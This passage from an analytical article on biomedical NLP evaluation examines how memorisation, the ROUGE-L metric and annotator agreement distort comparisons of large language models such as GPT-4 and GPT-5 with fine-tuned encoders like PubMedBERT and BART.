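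Memorised labels would raise a large model's score, so they can't explain why large models do badly at named entity recognition. If GPT-5 has memorised part of NCBI-Disease, its true gap with the fine-tuned models is wider than it appears. Such contamination is a greater concern on tasks where large models win.

On MedQA, for example, GPT-4o scored 0.888 and GPT-5 0.956. Suppose GPT-5 had memorised a share $q$ of the questions and answered the rest as accurately as GPT-4o:

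$$0.956 = q + (1-q)\times 0.888 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.61$$

If GPT-4o had memorised none of the questions, GPT-5 would need to have memorised about 61% of them for memorisation alone to explain the rise. That is a lot, but not impossible for a public question set.

Newly labelled text gives better evidence than old public test sets. GPT-5.4 still trailed the fine-tuned encoders on the new prion corpus, so their lead does not depend on those older sets. A more direct test of memorisation would label recent abstracts using an old dataset's guidelines and compare each model's scores on the old and new texts. The new abstracts might be harder, so a fine-tuned encoder could serve as a control. If the large model's score fell much further than the encoder's, memorisation would be the likely cause.

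### Metrics that reward imitation

Chen and colleagues' summarisation test shows how a metric can reward similarity to a dataset over quality. The task was to summarise a PubMed article, and the reference was the article's own abstract. The metric, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, though not necessarily side by side. If $L$ is the length of that sequence, $n$ the length of the summary and $r$ the length of the reference, then

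$$P=\frac{L}{n}, \qquad R=\frac{L}{r}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2L}{n+r}$$

A summary half as long as the abstract can score at most 0.67, even if every word matches. A good summary in different words may score much lower. The fine-tuned BART model had an advantage on both counts because it could learn the usual length and style of abstracts from the 117,108 articles and abstracts in the training data.

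Two resident doctors, one senior and one junior, rated summaries of 50 articles on a scale of 1 to 5. They did not know which model had written each summary, and the researchers had shuffled the order and put all the text in lower case.

| Model | ROUGE-L | Accuracy | Completeness | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, fine-tuned | 0.43 | 4.76 | 4.02 | 4.05 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 0.24 | 4.83 | 3.57 | 4.73 |
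| Llama 2, zero-shot | 0.12 | 3.42 | 2.20 | 2.53 |

GPT-4's summaries were more readable than BART's in 34 cases and less readable in one. BART's were more complete in 22 cases and GPT-4's in 9. Accuracy was about the same. BART's large lead in ROUGE-L thus reflects its advantage in completeness but does not capture GPT-4's advantage in readability. ROUGE-L still has some value, since it ranked Llama 2 last, as the doctors did.

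GPT-5 later had a ROUGE-L score of about 0.21 on the same dataset, slightly below GPT-4. Hou and colleagues found that its summaries were generally shorter than the abstracts, which automatically lowers the score. Without human ratings, it is unclear whether GPT-5's summaries were worse or only shorter.

Chen and colleagues argue that current biomedical datasets and metrics suit fine-tuned models and may be unfair to large general ones. Their argument also applies to named entity recognition, where exact-match F1 rewards a model for reproducing one annotation team's choices about where each entity begins and ends.

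### Human agreement as a ceiling

Human labels also limit what evaluators can conclude from a high score. If two annotators often disagree under the same guidelines, some test labels must be arbitrary or wrong, and a model that reads every sentence correctly will lose points on them.

The agreement rate is not a strict ceiling, however. Suppose each annotator applies the rules correctly in 90% of yes-or-no decisions, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

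$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$$

A model that always applied the rules correctly would match either annotator 90% of the time, although the annotators match each other only 82% of the time. If the annotators settle their differences before the test, the labels improve and the model could score higher. The same reasoning applies roughly to F1, although F1 is not a simple agreement rate.

A model can score above human agreement without understanding the text better than the annotators do. It can also gain points by learning the annotators' shared habits, including mistaken ones. Near the level of human agreement, a lead of two or three points could come from better reading or closer imitation, and it's impossible to tell which from the score alone. The same ambiguity applies to PubMedBERT's score on the prion corpus, which equals the annotators' agreement. The score shows that the model labels these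 abstracts about as consistently as a second annotator would, but it doesn't show that the model knows as much about prion disease.

### Choosing a system or estimating a capability

Anyone who needs output to follow fixed rules is right to count every departure as an error. A cancer registry's statistics would become inconsistent if a model applied sensible rules of its own. Murin kept "no" separate from "not documented" because an explicit denial can matter when a hospital checks the quality of its records. A model that answers "no" when the record doesn't mention a finding would report a denial the doctor never wrote.

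The objection to exact scoring is weakest when the prompt contains the rules, because a model that breaks a clear written rule has a real weakness. Such errors may explain some of the points GPT-4o still lost in Zhao and Goto's tests. If the prompt omits the rules, the same error may only show that the model couldn't infer them.

To compare systems fairly, users should test each complete system as they would run it, with whatever labels, guidelines and dictionaries they can supply. The test set should follow the users' own rules, and the comparison should include cost and speed. Obeidat and colleagues found that their generative models cost 10 to 100 times as much to run as the encoders, so they recommend encoders when the difference in accuracy is small or users need immediate answers.

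Estimating a model's capability requires a different test, in which researchers write prompts for that model, allow it to reason, give it the annotation rules and check whether its errors are misreadings or differences of convention. A user with the full NCBI-Disease training set has good reason to prefer PubMedBERT to GPT-5 with a simple prompt, but PubMedBERT's higher score is poor evidence that it knows more about disease.

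Fine-tuning can help researchers estimate what a general model can already do. A large gain from a few examples suggests that the model already had most of the ability, while a gain from thousands of examples may reflect new information that was missing from the prompts, such as the annotators' rules. To distinguish the two, researchers can tune the model on increasing numbers of examples and test each version on a second corpus annotated under different rules. Gains that carry over to the second corpus are more likely to reflect a general ability than knowledge of one dataset.
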